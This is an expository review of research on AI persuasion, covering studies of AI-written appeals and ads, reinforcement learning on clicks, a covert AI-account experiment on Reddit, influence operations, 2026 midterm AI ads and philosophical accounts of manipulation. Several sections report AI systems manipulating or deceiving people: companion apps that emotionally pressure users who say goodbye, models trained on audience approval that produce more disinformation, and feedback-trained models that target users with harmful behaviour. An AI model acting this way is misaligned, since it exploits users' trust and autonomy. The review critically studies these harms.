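When the researchers contacted their participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals, and most of the effect had disappeared.

| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| People | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

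AI's lead fell from 5.6 points to 1.5 but remained statistically significant. An effect that lasts this long is hard to explain as participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The researchers had also considered whether AI's long, fast messages might produce shallow agreement that fades sooner, but AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as human persuaders did.

The effect on donations was no longer measurable about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. When participants received another £1 bonus, those who had talked to Claude donated no more than the control group.

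For the council, timing could matter more than the choice of persuader. A conversation the week before a vote on the levy might shift a resident's view by several points, but one held the previous spring would have little effect by polling day.

### Donation appeals with true, false and no tailoring

AI might also write better appeals because it tailors them to readers better. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested this in two preregistered experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six social media posts from six cancer charities and could split a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. In each set, one post was generic, one was tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one was tailored to someone quite different.

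AI's posts earned more than human posts, with 14.2% of the bonus per post against 12.7% in the first experiment and 13.3% against 10.5% in the second. If this advantage came from tailoring, it should be larger for correctly tailored posts than for generic ones. But it did not depend significantly on tailoring in either experiment, which suggests that AI's posts were better written in general.

The human writers in the first experiment had academic training in behavioural science. In the second, they were ordinary Americans who wrote the tailored posts for people like themselves and competed for $10 prizes. GPT-4.5 outperformed both groups, though neither included professional fundraisers.

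Tailoring had mixed results. In the first experiment, correctly tailored posts earned no more than generic ones, and false tailoring reduced donations. In the second, correctly tailored posts earned 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely tailored ones. Caffier and colleagues suggest that tailoring worked this time because the human writers knew their audience. If so, the human posts should have gained more from tailoring than the AI posts, which were reused from the first experiment. The gains did not differ significantly, so the explanation is doubtful.

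Tailoring posts to a wrong reader profile lowered the ratings of AI posts more than those of human posts. In the second experiment, readers rated falsely tailored AI posts at 4.55 out of 7 for persuasiveness and generic ones at 4.94, while ratings of human posts barely changed. GPT-4.5 may have followed its instructions more thoroughly than the human writers did, which would make a mismatch more obvious. A council with unreliable data on its residents would do better to have the model write one generic letter.

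These donations measure preferences between appeals. Each participant saw all six posts on one page and had 10 cents to divide, so giving more to one charity left less for the others or for the participant. The experiments don't show that a charity would raise more in total by switching to AI.

The posts also suggest that AI's advantage doesn't come only from providing more information. Posts could be at most 280 characters long, and in the first experiment GPT-4.5's were slightly shorter than the human ones, but it still had a small lead. Its posts contained more positive emotion and moral language, but also longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Any of these differences, including the emotion, could have helped.

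### Emotion, fit and the contests nobody has held

Tailoring probably doesn't explain why AI was more persuasive than expert debaters in these conversations. Neither side began with a profile that the other lacked, and both could respond to what the person wrote. Limiting the AI's message length and speed didn't reduce its skill at judging people, so if that skill were better than the debaters', some of its lead should have remained, but none did. This argument isn't conclusive, because short messages also leave less room to answer several objections at once.

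Emotion is harder to rule out. In the attitude experiments, models instructed to use information were more persuasive than people, which shows that AI doesn't need emotional appeals to beat people at changing opinions on policy. The experiments don't show how AI's emotional appeals would compare with a person's. Testing that would require assigning the same strategy to both. The comparison would be especially useful for attempts to change what people do, where facts about an issue seem to matter less.

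The chat rules may also have held the human persuaders back. The researchers blocked copying and pasting for everyone to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner can paste in a prepared paragraph with sources, which would remove some of AI's advantage in speed. These experiments also haven't tested the models against experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

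Nearly all of these comparisons took place in writing. People can see and hear a canvasser at their door, and walking away from a person is harder than closing a browser window. These advantages may matter less than they seem to, because studies have found that political videos persuaded only slightly better than text and that skilled listening added nothing to video conversations. But these findings don't establish how an in-person canvasser would compare with a chatbot.

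Existing relationships could matter more. Every persuader in the expert study was a stranger, but people often hear about politics from friends and about vaccines from their doctor. The resident who worries about pensioners may give more weight to two sentences from a neighbour whose kitchen flooded than to 37 claims from a chatbot, but none of these experiments tested that.

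## Evidence from live platforms, advertisements and influence campaigns

On a live platform, people can scroll past a message, and the platform decides who sees it. Field studies include these obstacles, but researchers have less control over who sees what, and most studies measure clicks or comments instead of opinions. Reports on influence campaigns and elections often show only that someone used AI to try to persuade people, not whether it worked.

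### Tailored ads on Meta's platforms

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues tested tailored ads on Meta's platforms in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026). They had three language models write ads for newspaper articles, aimed at women, men, people aged 18 to 24 or people aged 55 and over. Linguistic tailoring changed the tone and form of address. Conceptual tailoring added a theme that wasn't in the article, such as nostalgia in ads for older readers. Contextual tailoring emphasised the parts of the article most likely to interest the target group.

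After GPT-4o scored all 780 ads, the researchers picked the best ones for a single travel article and ran them in the UK for three days, alongside a generic ad and an image-only ad. The table shows the share of people reached who liked, shared, saved or commented.

| Audience | Image only | Generic text | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
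| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55 and over | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

No kind of tailoring had a significant overall effect, but linguistic tailoring significantly reduced engagement among older adults. Each ad reached only 480 to 820 people, so the margin of error on the difference between two ads is 4 to 5 percentage points. In a simple comparison of engagement rates, linguistic tailoring was 6 points ahead of generic text among women and young adults, and 5 points behind it among older adults. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the table allows 12 such comparisons, but the data are at least as consistent with an effect that differs between groups as with no effect.

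The test also wasn't a true randomised experiment, as El Fraihi and colleagues acknowledge. Meta's tool divides the audience into separate groups, but within each group the platform shows the ad to the people it predicts will engage, so the women who saw the linguistic ad may have differed from those who saw the generic one.

Tailored ads usually cost less per engagement. Among young adults, the linguistic ad cost 10 euro cents per engagement and the generic one 13. The researchers conclude that the platform favours tailored text even when users don't respond to it more. But the cost per engagement falls automatically when more people engage, and in every group the ad with the highest engagement rate also had the lowest cost. The lower cost may therefore reflect the same small differences in engagement rather than favourable treatment by the platform.

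The researchers also surveyed 800 people from the same four groups. Men, women and young adults most often chose the generic ad as the most appealing and the one they would engage with, although women and young adults had engaged with it least in the live test. Older adults thought their peers would like the linguistic ad best, but it had the lowest engagement of any text among older users. These mismatches are a reason to be cautious about surveys of AI-written ads, including the one by Meguellati and colleagues, in which people preferred AI-written ads to human-written ones.

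In a third experiment, the researchers set no target audience and let the platform choose who saw each ad. When the ads had only an image, 62.7% of the people reached were men. Linguistic tailoring for women reduced this to 54.4%, and contextual tailoring for young adults raised their share from 40.9% to 49.1%. But linguistic and conceptual tailoring for older adults cut their share from 14.1% to about 8%. If the council ran its letter about grandparents as an ad and let the platform choose the audience, it might reach fewer of the older residents it wanted.

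Delivery also mattered in a Google test reported in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025). AI-written titles for a retailer's ads drew 10.3% fewer clicks, mostly because the ads appeared less often. Views fell by 7.7%, and clicks per view fell by about 3%.

*Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025), a rare live test of emotional tone, randomly assigned 282 users of a travel-planning service to a chatbot with an enthusiastic tone, an expressionless tone or no instruction about tone. Users of the enthusiastic chatbot wrote longer messages. But users of both the enthusiastic and the expressionless chatbots bought more subscriptions than users of the one without an instruction, so enthusiasm can't explain the difference in sales.

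### Ad text trained on clicks

Meta offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their ad text and lets them choose which versions to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained AdLlama, a new model for the tool. The previous model had learned by imitating a set of chosen ads.

The training signal came from advertisers who had already tested several texts with the same image, title and target audience. The researchers paired these texts and trained a reward model to give a higher score to the one with the higher click-through rate, which is the share of views that lead to a click. They then used reinforcement learning to make the writing model produce texts that maximise, on average,

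$$r(x, y) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0) - \alpha \, \mathrm{length}(y)$$

where r is the score for rewriting the original text x as y. The KL term measures how far the model π has moved from a reference version π₀, and the last term discourages long texts, which the model otherwise tended to write. The constants β and α set the strength of the two penalties. The formula has no term for accuracy or tone.

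For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained by imitation. The advertisers created about 640,000 versions of their ads. AdLlama raised the click-through rate to about 3.3%, compared with about 3.1% for the imitation model, a relative increase of 6.7%. The increase is statistically significant (p = .03) but imprecisely estimated, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%.

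This experiment compares two AI models, so it doesn't show whether AI writes better ads than people. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions, and Meta's system favours the versions that perform best, so part of the gain may come from having more versions to choose from. Clicks are only a stand-in for sales, which were too rare to train on.

In another live test, *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) compared AI-refined ads with human ones. The best AI-refined ad got 45.1% more engagement than the best human ad, and the top six of 50 ads were all AI-refined. But the ad that a predictive model had ranked first finished 43rd, so the sender still had to test the ads on real people to find the good ones.

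### Why clicks can favour alarming or agreeable text

A system trained on clicks can learn to write emotional text without being told to. Suppose advertisers have tested 1,000 pairs of texts about flood defences, and the more alarming text got more clicks in 600. A reward model trained on these pairs will learn to score alarming text higher, and reinforcement learning will then train the writing model to produce more of it. Brady and colleagues found that moral-emotional words are associated with more sharing, which makes this plausible. But the AdLlama test measured clicks, so it doesn't show whether the ads became more emotional.

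Training on clicks can also favour text that agrees with the reader, because supporters click more. Suppose a platform shows an ad to equal numbers of the levy's supporters and opponents, and 5% of supporters and 1% of opponents click on it. A new text that raises the supporters' rate to 7% would gain more clicks than one that raises the opponents' rate to 2%. Training would favour the first text, even if only the second changed anyone's mind.

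Training on people's approval carries a similar risk. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that authoritative language can lead human raters to approve wrong answers, which teaches the model to sound authoritative. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), training on feedback from simulated users produced harmful behaviour targeted at users. The paper adds that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do highly harmful things occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback. These cases fit the paper's results but are too few to establish the cause.

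### Training for approval and the effect on honesty

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured how competing for an audience affects models' honesty. They trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers chose between them and gave their reasons. They then trained the model on the winning message. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' reasons.

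GPT-4o checked the messages for problems before and after training. The table shows results for the second version. The win rate is how often simulated readers preferred the trained model to the original, so 50% means no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
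| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful, but one trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. The share of populist campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. In one example, a candidate who had defended the Constitution in general terms now defended it against the "radical progressive left".

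The paper's headline figures are relative increases, which make small changes look large. The "188.6% more disinformation" refers to Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% on social media, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts, which is too large to be chance. The "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" refers to Llama's rise from about 23 to 27 of 1,024 sales pitches, which could easily be chance. Llama's social media posts became both more accurate and more popular, so competition doesn't always reduce honesty.

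The competition also may not have caused all of the increases. Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often after training but barely won more readers, so fine-tuning itself may have made the model less accurate. Training a model on randomly chosen messages instead of winning ones would test this.

El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated win rate. The result doesn't show that people preferred the misleading pitches in particular.

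### The secret experiment on Reddit

Users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their mind, even partly. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers had AI-run accounts take part in these discussions without telling anyone.

The withdrawn draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the accounts worked. They skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, and the system randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. For tailored replies, one language model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. Language models then drafted 16 replies, another model chose one through a knockout tournament, and the account posted it, typically after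 about 15 minutes.

| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the poster's inferred profile | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic, written from the post alone | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| From a model fine-tuned on past successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments on the forum | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The tailoring effect was therefore 1.2 percentage points. With about 160 posts in each group, the margin of error is around 8 points, so the experiment can't show whether the profiles helped. As in the conversation experiments, even the generic replies could respond to what the person had written.

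The widely reported finding that AI was three to six times as persuasive as humans is weaker than it looks. The researchers didn't randomly assign any posts to human writers. The human figure includes direct replies from anyone on the forum, even a hasty sentence, while each AI reply was the best of 16 candidates. The draft paper reports that adjusting for how quickly replies appeared didn't change the results, but the human and AI replies also differed in other ways.

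The researchers also discarded posts that their authors later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. If people who dislike being contradicted are more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posters were unusually open to persuasion. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. This rate can't replace the draft's figures because the accounts wrote more than one comment per post on average.

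Tailored replies did better than 98% of the forum's experts, meaning users who had already earned at least 30 deltas and still commented regularly. This comparison is harder to dismiss, but it isn't controlled either, because experts choose which posts to answer.

The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the draft states that a researcher reviewed every comment before it appeared. The researchers planned to inform the forum only afterwards. When its moderators learned of the experiment, they told users, "We think this was wrong" (Live Science, *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*). One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told The Washington Post (2025) that the researchers' actions left him feeling violated. The programmer Simon Willison acknowledged the human review in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) but objected that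 the comments were unrequested and undisclosed.

The researchers argued for a field experiment because paid participants know they are being observed, which may change how they behave. That is a real weakness of laboratory studies, but it doesn't justify the lack of consent. The posters had asked for arguments, presumably from other people, and had not agreed to take part in research or to have a model infer their ethnicity and politics. Other researchers, as in the comparisons with expert persuaders, have obtained participants' consent without telling them whether they were talking to an AI. The team abandoned the study after the backlash, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

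### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

AI companions are chatbots that companies market as friends, partners or sources of emotional support. Many of these companies earn more from advertising, subscriptions or purchases when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how such apps reply when a user says goodbye. Across three datasets, users said goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations, and more often in longer ones, so an app has a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

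The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user in six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

De Freitas and colleagues' average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including it lowers the average to 31.2%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others pressed the user to answer, hinted at something the user would miss or described physically holding the user back.

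This is good evidence that such replies are common, but not that the companies designed them. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and users write many of the characters on such apps. A clingy reply might come from a character's description, training for engagement or romantic fiction in the training data.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

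| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye (control) | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Refusal to let the user go | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Plea not to abandon it | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

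De Freitas and colleagues describe the effect as up to 14 times more engagement. The number of messages increased by close to that much, but time increased only about sixfold, to just over a minute and a half. Pleading worked least well, and they found no statistical evidence that guilt kept people talking. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five manipulative replies, but enjoyment explained none of the increase.

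The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75.4%, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 42.8% they replied politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot. The added engagement therefore often came from people who were still trying to say goodbye. A control reply with a harmless question, such as what the person was doing that evening, would have helped separate the effect of emotional pressure from the habit of answering when spoken to.

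These tactics may also drive users away. In a final experiment, they made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to quit the app or criticise it to others, especially when the reply was coercive or needy. But these were stated intentions, and none of the experiments followed people over months of real use. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes a wider set of such practices, which it calls relationship-based deceptive patterns. It reports that users also run into limits on how much they can talk, which the researchers see as a way for companies to make money from the relationship.

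### Influence campaigns

Most public evidence about covert campaigns comes from AI companies that found them among their own users. OpenAI rates their impact on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six and measures how far a campaign spread but not whether it changed opinions. Category One campaigns are active on one platform with no sign of spreading further, while Category Two campaigns are active on several platforms with little evidence that real people picked them up.

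OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to make comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The campaign built directly on a worry many Americans already had. In its full *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), OpenAI says it found no evidence that the campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. A second group of accounts, which falsely claimed that ChatGPT user data had leaked, reached only Category One, according to OpenAI. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI is not neutral, because it wants to build data centres.

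Other campaigns used AI to reach people in several languages. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that promoted a fake think tank that claimed to be based in Israel. *OpenAI Exposes Russian Influence Campaign Behind Fake Think Tank*, by the security company Gridinsoft, reported that the campaign used AI to write multilingual posts that sent readers to the think tank's website, but that typical posts got few views.

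OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one. The Russian operation received OpenAI's highest rating so far, Category Five, and was the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). However, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with it.

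*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. But much of what their fake research centre published was original work by local employees, who didn't know they were working for Russia. The rating therefore reflects the whole operation and is little evidence of how persuasive the AI-written text was.

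The Iranian operation invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Operatives told their superiors that news outlets had picked up false stories, but they had a strong incentive to exaggerate.

Audience figures can also be misleading. One account in another operation had 17,000 followers, but OpenAI warned that the operators had probably taken over an old account and its followers. A Russian operation's YouTube channel with an AI newsreader got about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them more widely.

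These reports can't show how common such campaigns are, because OpenAI sees only how its own models are used and describes only the accounts it catches. A campaign that runs an open model on its own computers would not appear. Weak results among the campaigns OpenAI caught may also be a poor guide to how well more careful ones work.

### The 2026 American midterms

Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm elections, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That was more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, which implies a 2024 total of about $60,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90% of the ads. *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had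 found more than 220 such ads by mid-October. More than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Much of this advertising appealed to existing dislikes. Republican campaigns used AI to show their opponents next to polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to a New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). A campaign can show the same video to every Republican viewer, so such ads don't require tailoring to individuals.

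The election gave little sign that the ads worked. Republicans suffered heavy losses, and James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes), won the Senate race in Texas. But the headline of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, goes further than this evidence allows, because Republicans might have lost by more or by less without the ads. The $187 million total shows how much campaigns used AI, but measuring its effect would require a comparison with similar voters who didn't see the ads.

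AI text messages come closer to the conversations in experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, from October 2026, describes chatbots that use campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them despite being "personally pretty against AI", because he wanted voters to feel that someone was listening.

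Records from such conversations could make later tailoring easier. In *Postmortem of AI ads*, Javaid (2026) expects that data AI companies gathered during this election will help aim future ads at very specific audiences. A campaign could also test whether its text conversations changed anyone's vote by withholding messages from a random tenth of its list and later surveying both groups.

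## When tuning counts as manipulation, and whether disclosure protects people

Critics often call emotional and tailored messages manipulative, and their most common proposal is to make senders disclose that they use AI. Whether disclosure could work depends partly on what manipulation is. If manipulation is essentially hidden influence, disclosing the influence should stop it from being manipulative. On other accounts, people can still be manipulated when they know exactly what a sender is doing.

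### Four accounts of manipulation

One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. A literal reading excludes guilt trips and nagging, because people notice and think about them. But counting every influence other than rational argument as manipulation would include graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and even dressing up for a job interview.

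*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. Manipulators usually exploit weaknesses in how people decide, and often target a particular person's weaknesses, but the influence only has to be hidden to count as manipulation. People can therefore manipulate someone with true information. In one example, a person who worries about gaining weight plans an evening of drinking. Friends secretly arrange for the person to come across accurate articles about the calories in alcohol, and the person decides not to drink.

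The philosopher Robert Noggle focuses instead on the faulty mental state that the manipulator tries to produce. A belief is faulty if it is false, attention if it dwells on something of little relevance, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. In 2025, Noggle extended the account to pressure such as nagging, which he argued works by getting people to act against their better judgement. Susser and colleagues object to the earlier version because the friends in their example manipulated the drinker's decision even though they improved it.

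Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons for doing so. Unlike the view that manipulation is hidden influence, this definition covers manipulation that the target can see. In Klenk's example, an online marketing expert who hadn't planned to have children sees more and more ads for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision.

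Susser and colleagues would reply that open influence either leaves people no acceptable alternative, which makes it coercion, or gives them bad reasons that they remain free to reject. Klenk answers that their view oddly implies that influence stops being manipulation whenever the target sees through it. That puts part of the responsibility on the victim and encourages governments to educate the public instead of restricting senders.

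### A frightening letter, a fitting argument and a well-timed appeal

The accounts differ on which of three things the council might do would count as manipulation. It could describe the danger of a flood frighteningly but accurately. It could send the true argument about grandparents to the resident who values tradition. Or it could wait until a burst pipe has soaked a resident's kitchen and send its appeal that night.

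| Account | Justified fear appeal | True argument suited to the reader's values | Message timed to distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No, if the reader still weighs the argument | No | Yes, if distress stops the reader from thinking it through |
| Hidden influence | No, if the sender and purpose are plain | Yes, if the reader doesn't know about the tailoring | Yes, if the reader doesn't know about the timing |
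| Faulty mental state | Only if the fear exceeds the danger | Only if it leaves a false or lopsided picture | Yes, if distress distorts the reader's judgement |
| Indifference to reasons | Depends on why the sender chose fear | Depends on why the sender chose the argument | Yes, if the sender only wanted an easier target |

Susser and colleagues discuss the graphic warnings on cigarette packets as an example of an appeal to fear. Smokers can easily guess why the pictures are there and roughly how they work, so nothing relevant is hidden. If it emerged that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require the warnings, the same pictures would count as manipulative.

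The letter about grandparents is harder to judge. The resident knows who sent it and what the council wants, but not that her survey answers determined which version she got. Susser and colleagues judge the political firm Cambridge Analytica partly on whether people knew about the tailoring, and voters were unlikely to know that it had tailored advertisements to them, or how. Their standard also depends on what people expect. Few people would feel deceived if a canvasser noticed a child's bicycle in the hall and started talking about schools. If people come to assume that every message is tailored, the same letter will no longer count as hidden influence.

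The appeal after the burst pipe is the closest to an agreed case of manipulation. Susser and colleagues describe a leaked document from 2017, according to which Facebook could identify moments when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook denied offering to aim advertisements at such moments, but Susser and colleagues conclude that doing so would undoubtedly be manipulative. A chatbot that secretly adapts to a person's heart rate, like the one Wei and colleagues tested, raises the same problem. Noggle's account still allows an exception. If the resident had been complacent about floods and the wet kitchen made her see the risk accurately, the timing would have improved her judgement.

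Susser and colleagues count only intended influence as manipulation, but an AI system that tries many messages and keeps whichever works best may have no intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses, including dropping the requirement of intent and blaming designers who took too little care. Klenk's account fits such systems well, because a reward model that picks the most persuasive of 12 drafts does so regardless of whether the winner gives the reader a reason or plays on a weakness. But his account also covers much harmless influence, such as parents getting small children to bed, and Klenk accepts that careless influence is often permissible. Showing that a system manipulates in this sense therefore doesn't show that using it is wrong.

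### Emotion as a response to reasons

Some emotional appeals may be part of good reasoning. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define rational persuasion as giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They accept that sensible deliberation takes relevant emotions into account. For example, someone who reads that a breach could drown their neighbours and feels nothing has arguably not understood the letter.

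An emotion can fit the danger without supporting the proposal. Fear of a flood is reasonable whether or not another metre of wall would prevent one, and a frightened reader may not stop to check. In Chen and colleagues' study, readers were worse at identifying fallacies after a model had made the arguments more emotional. Several emotions can also fit the same situation. Fear of the river is appropriate, and so is concern for a pensioner who can't spare £40, so a sender who evokes only one can bias the decision without exaggerating anything.

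This objection doesn't rule out emotional appeals, but it means that an accurate fear is not enough to justify one. The council's letter would be easier to defend if it gave as much prominence to the evidence that the wall would work as to the breach, and if it mentioned the cost to poorer households.

### Tailoring as respect for the audience

El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in tailoring, and suggest that fitting rational arguments to a person can even be a responsibility. For example, someone with a history of burnout should hear the reasons for taking a break that apply to them. An argument in technical language that the listener can't follow doesn't count as rational persuasion. Similarly, answering the resident's worry about pensioners in a letter takes her objection seriously.

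But senders may choose reasons because they work, not because they are good. The philosopher Claudia Mills describes manipulators as people who treat reasons as "causal levers", for whom a bad reason can work as well as a good one. The political theorist Keith Dowding would go further and bar democratic persuaders from appealing to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. A council that has a model write loyalty, fairness and patriotic versions of one letter would probably break this rule.

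That rule seems too strict. A doctor who isn't religious can truthfully tell a religious patient that their faith permits a transfusion, and this is a relevant reason for the patient, though not for the doctor. Mills's point is harder to reject, because it applies only to senders who offer reasons they believe to be bad. Neither rule addresses another problem with tailoring. When each resident sees a different case for the levy, nobody can notice that the council has promised one street a lower charge and another a higher wall. Publishing every version would largely solve this.

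El-Sayed and colleagues also warn that tailoring makes manipulation more effective, for instance when a sender uses fearmongering on someone prone to anxiety. A sender can use the same profile to persuade fairly or to manipulate, so readers who know that a message is tailored still know little about whether it is fair.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from persuasion. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, caused by the manipulative parts of a message regardless of the outcome. Outcome harm results from the changed belief or action. Rational persuasion can cause only outcome harm, as when good arguments for a healthier diet lead someone to develop an eating disorder. Manipulation always causes process harm, even when it leaves the person better off, as it did the drinker with the calorie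 articles.

They recommend that developers pay more attention to process harm. People broadly agree that manipulation is wrong, but the same outcome can be good for one person and bad for another. For example, counting calories may help someone who is overweight and endanger someone who is underweight. Developers can also examine a model's messages before knowing their effects.

Akbulut and colleagues measured process harm by the frequency of manipulative cues and outcome harm by changes in beliefs and behaviour. Both measures are rough. A count of fear appeals overstates process harm if it includes justified ones, and a changed belief may be an improvement. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their outcome measure captures rational persuasion as well as manipulation.

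Researchers also disagree about failed attempts. Akbulut and colleagues argue that trying to manipulate people can harm them even if it doesn't work. Susser and colleagues hold that a person has been manipulated only if the attempt succeeds, so they assess "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people.

### Too many facts to weigh

Giving people facts is the standard example of rational persuasion, but a chatbot can supply more facts than anyone can check. The AI that outperformed expert debaters gave about 37 per conversation. If the resident can't evaluate most of them, she may be persuaded by their number rather than their content. El-Sayed and colleagues describe technical arguments that the audience can't understand as manipulation masked as rational persuasion. The same reasoning could apply to clear arguments when there are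 too many to evaluate.

The charge of manipulation is strongest when the facts are unreliable. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the information strategy made GPT-4o less accurate, so many people probably came away with false beliefs, which count as faulty under Noggle's account. The models also had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, so their influence was hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense, even when their claims were accurate.

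However, a large number of claims doesn't by itself show that judgement has failed. Someone who learns ten relevant things about the river ought to change their mind more than someone who learns two. To test whether many claims overwhelm people's judgement, researchers could randomly assign people to read sound or flawed arguments, with few or many claims, and measure how well they tell good arguments from bad ones. If people given many claims became equally persuaded by both, their judgement would have failed.

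### Labels that identify the author as AI

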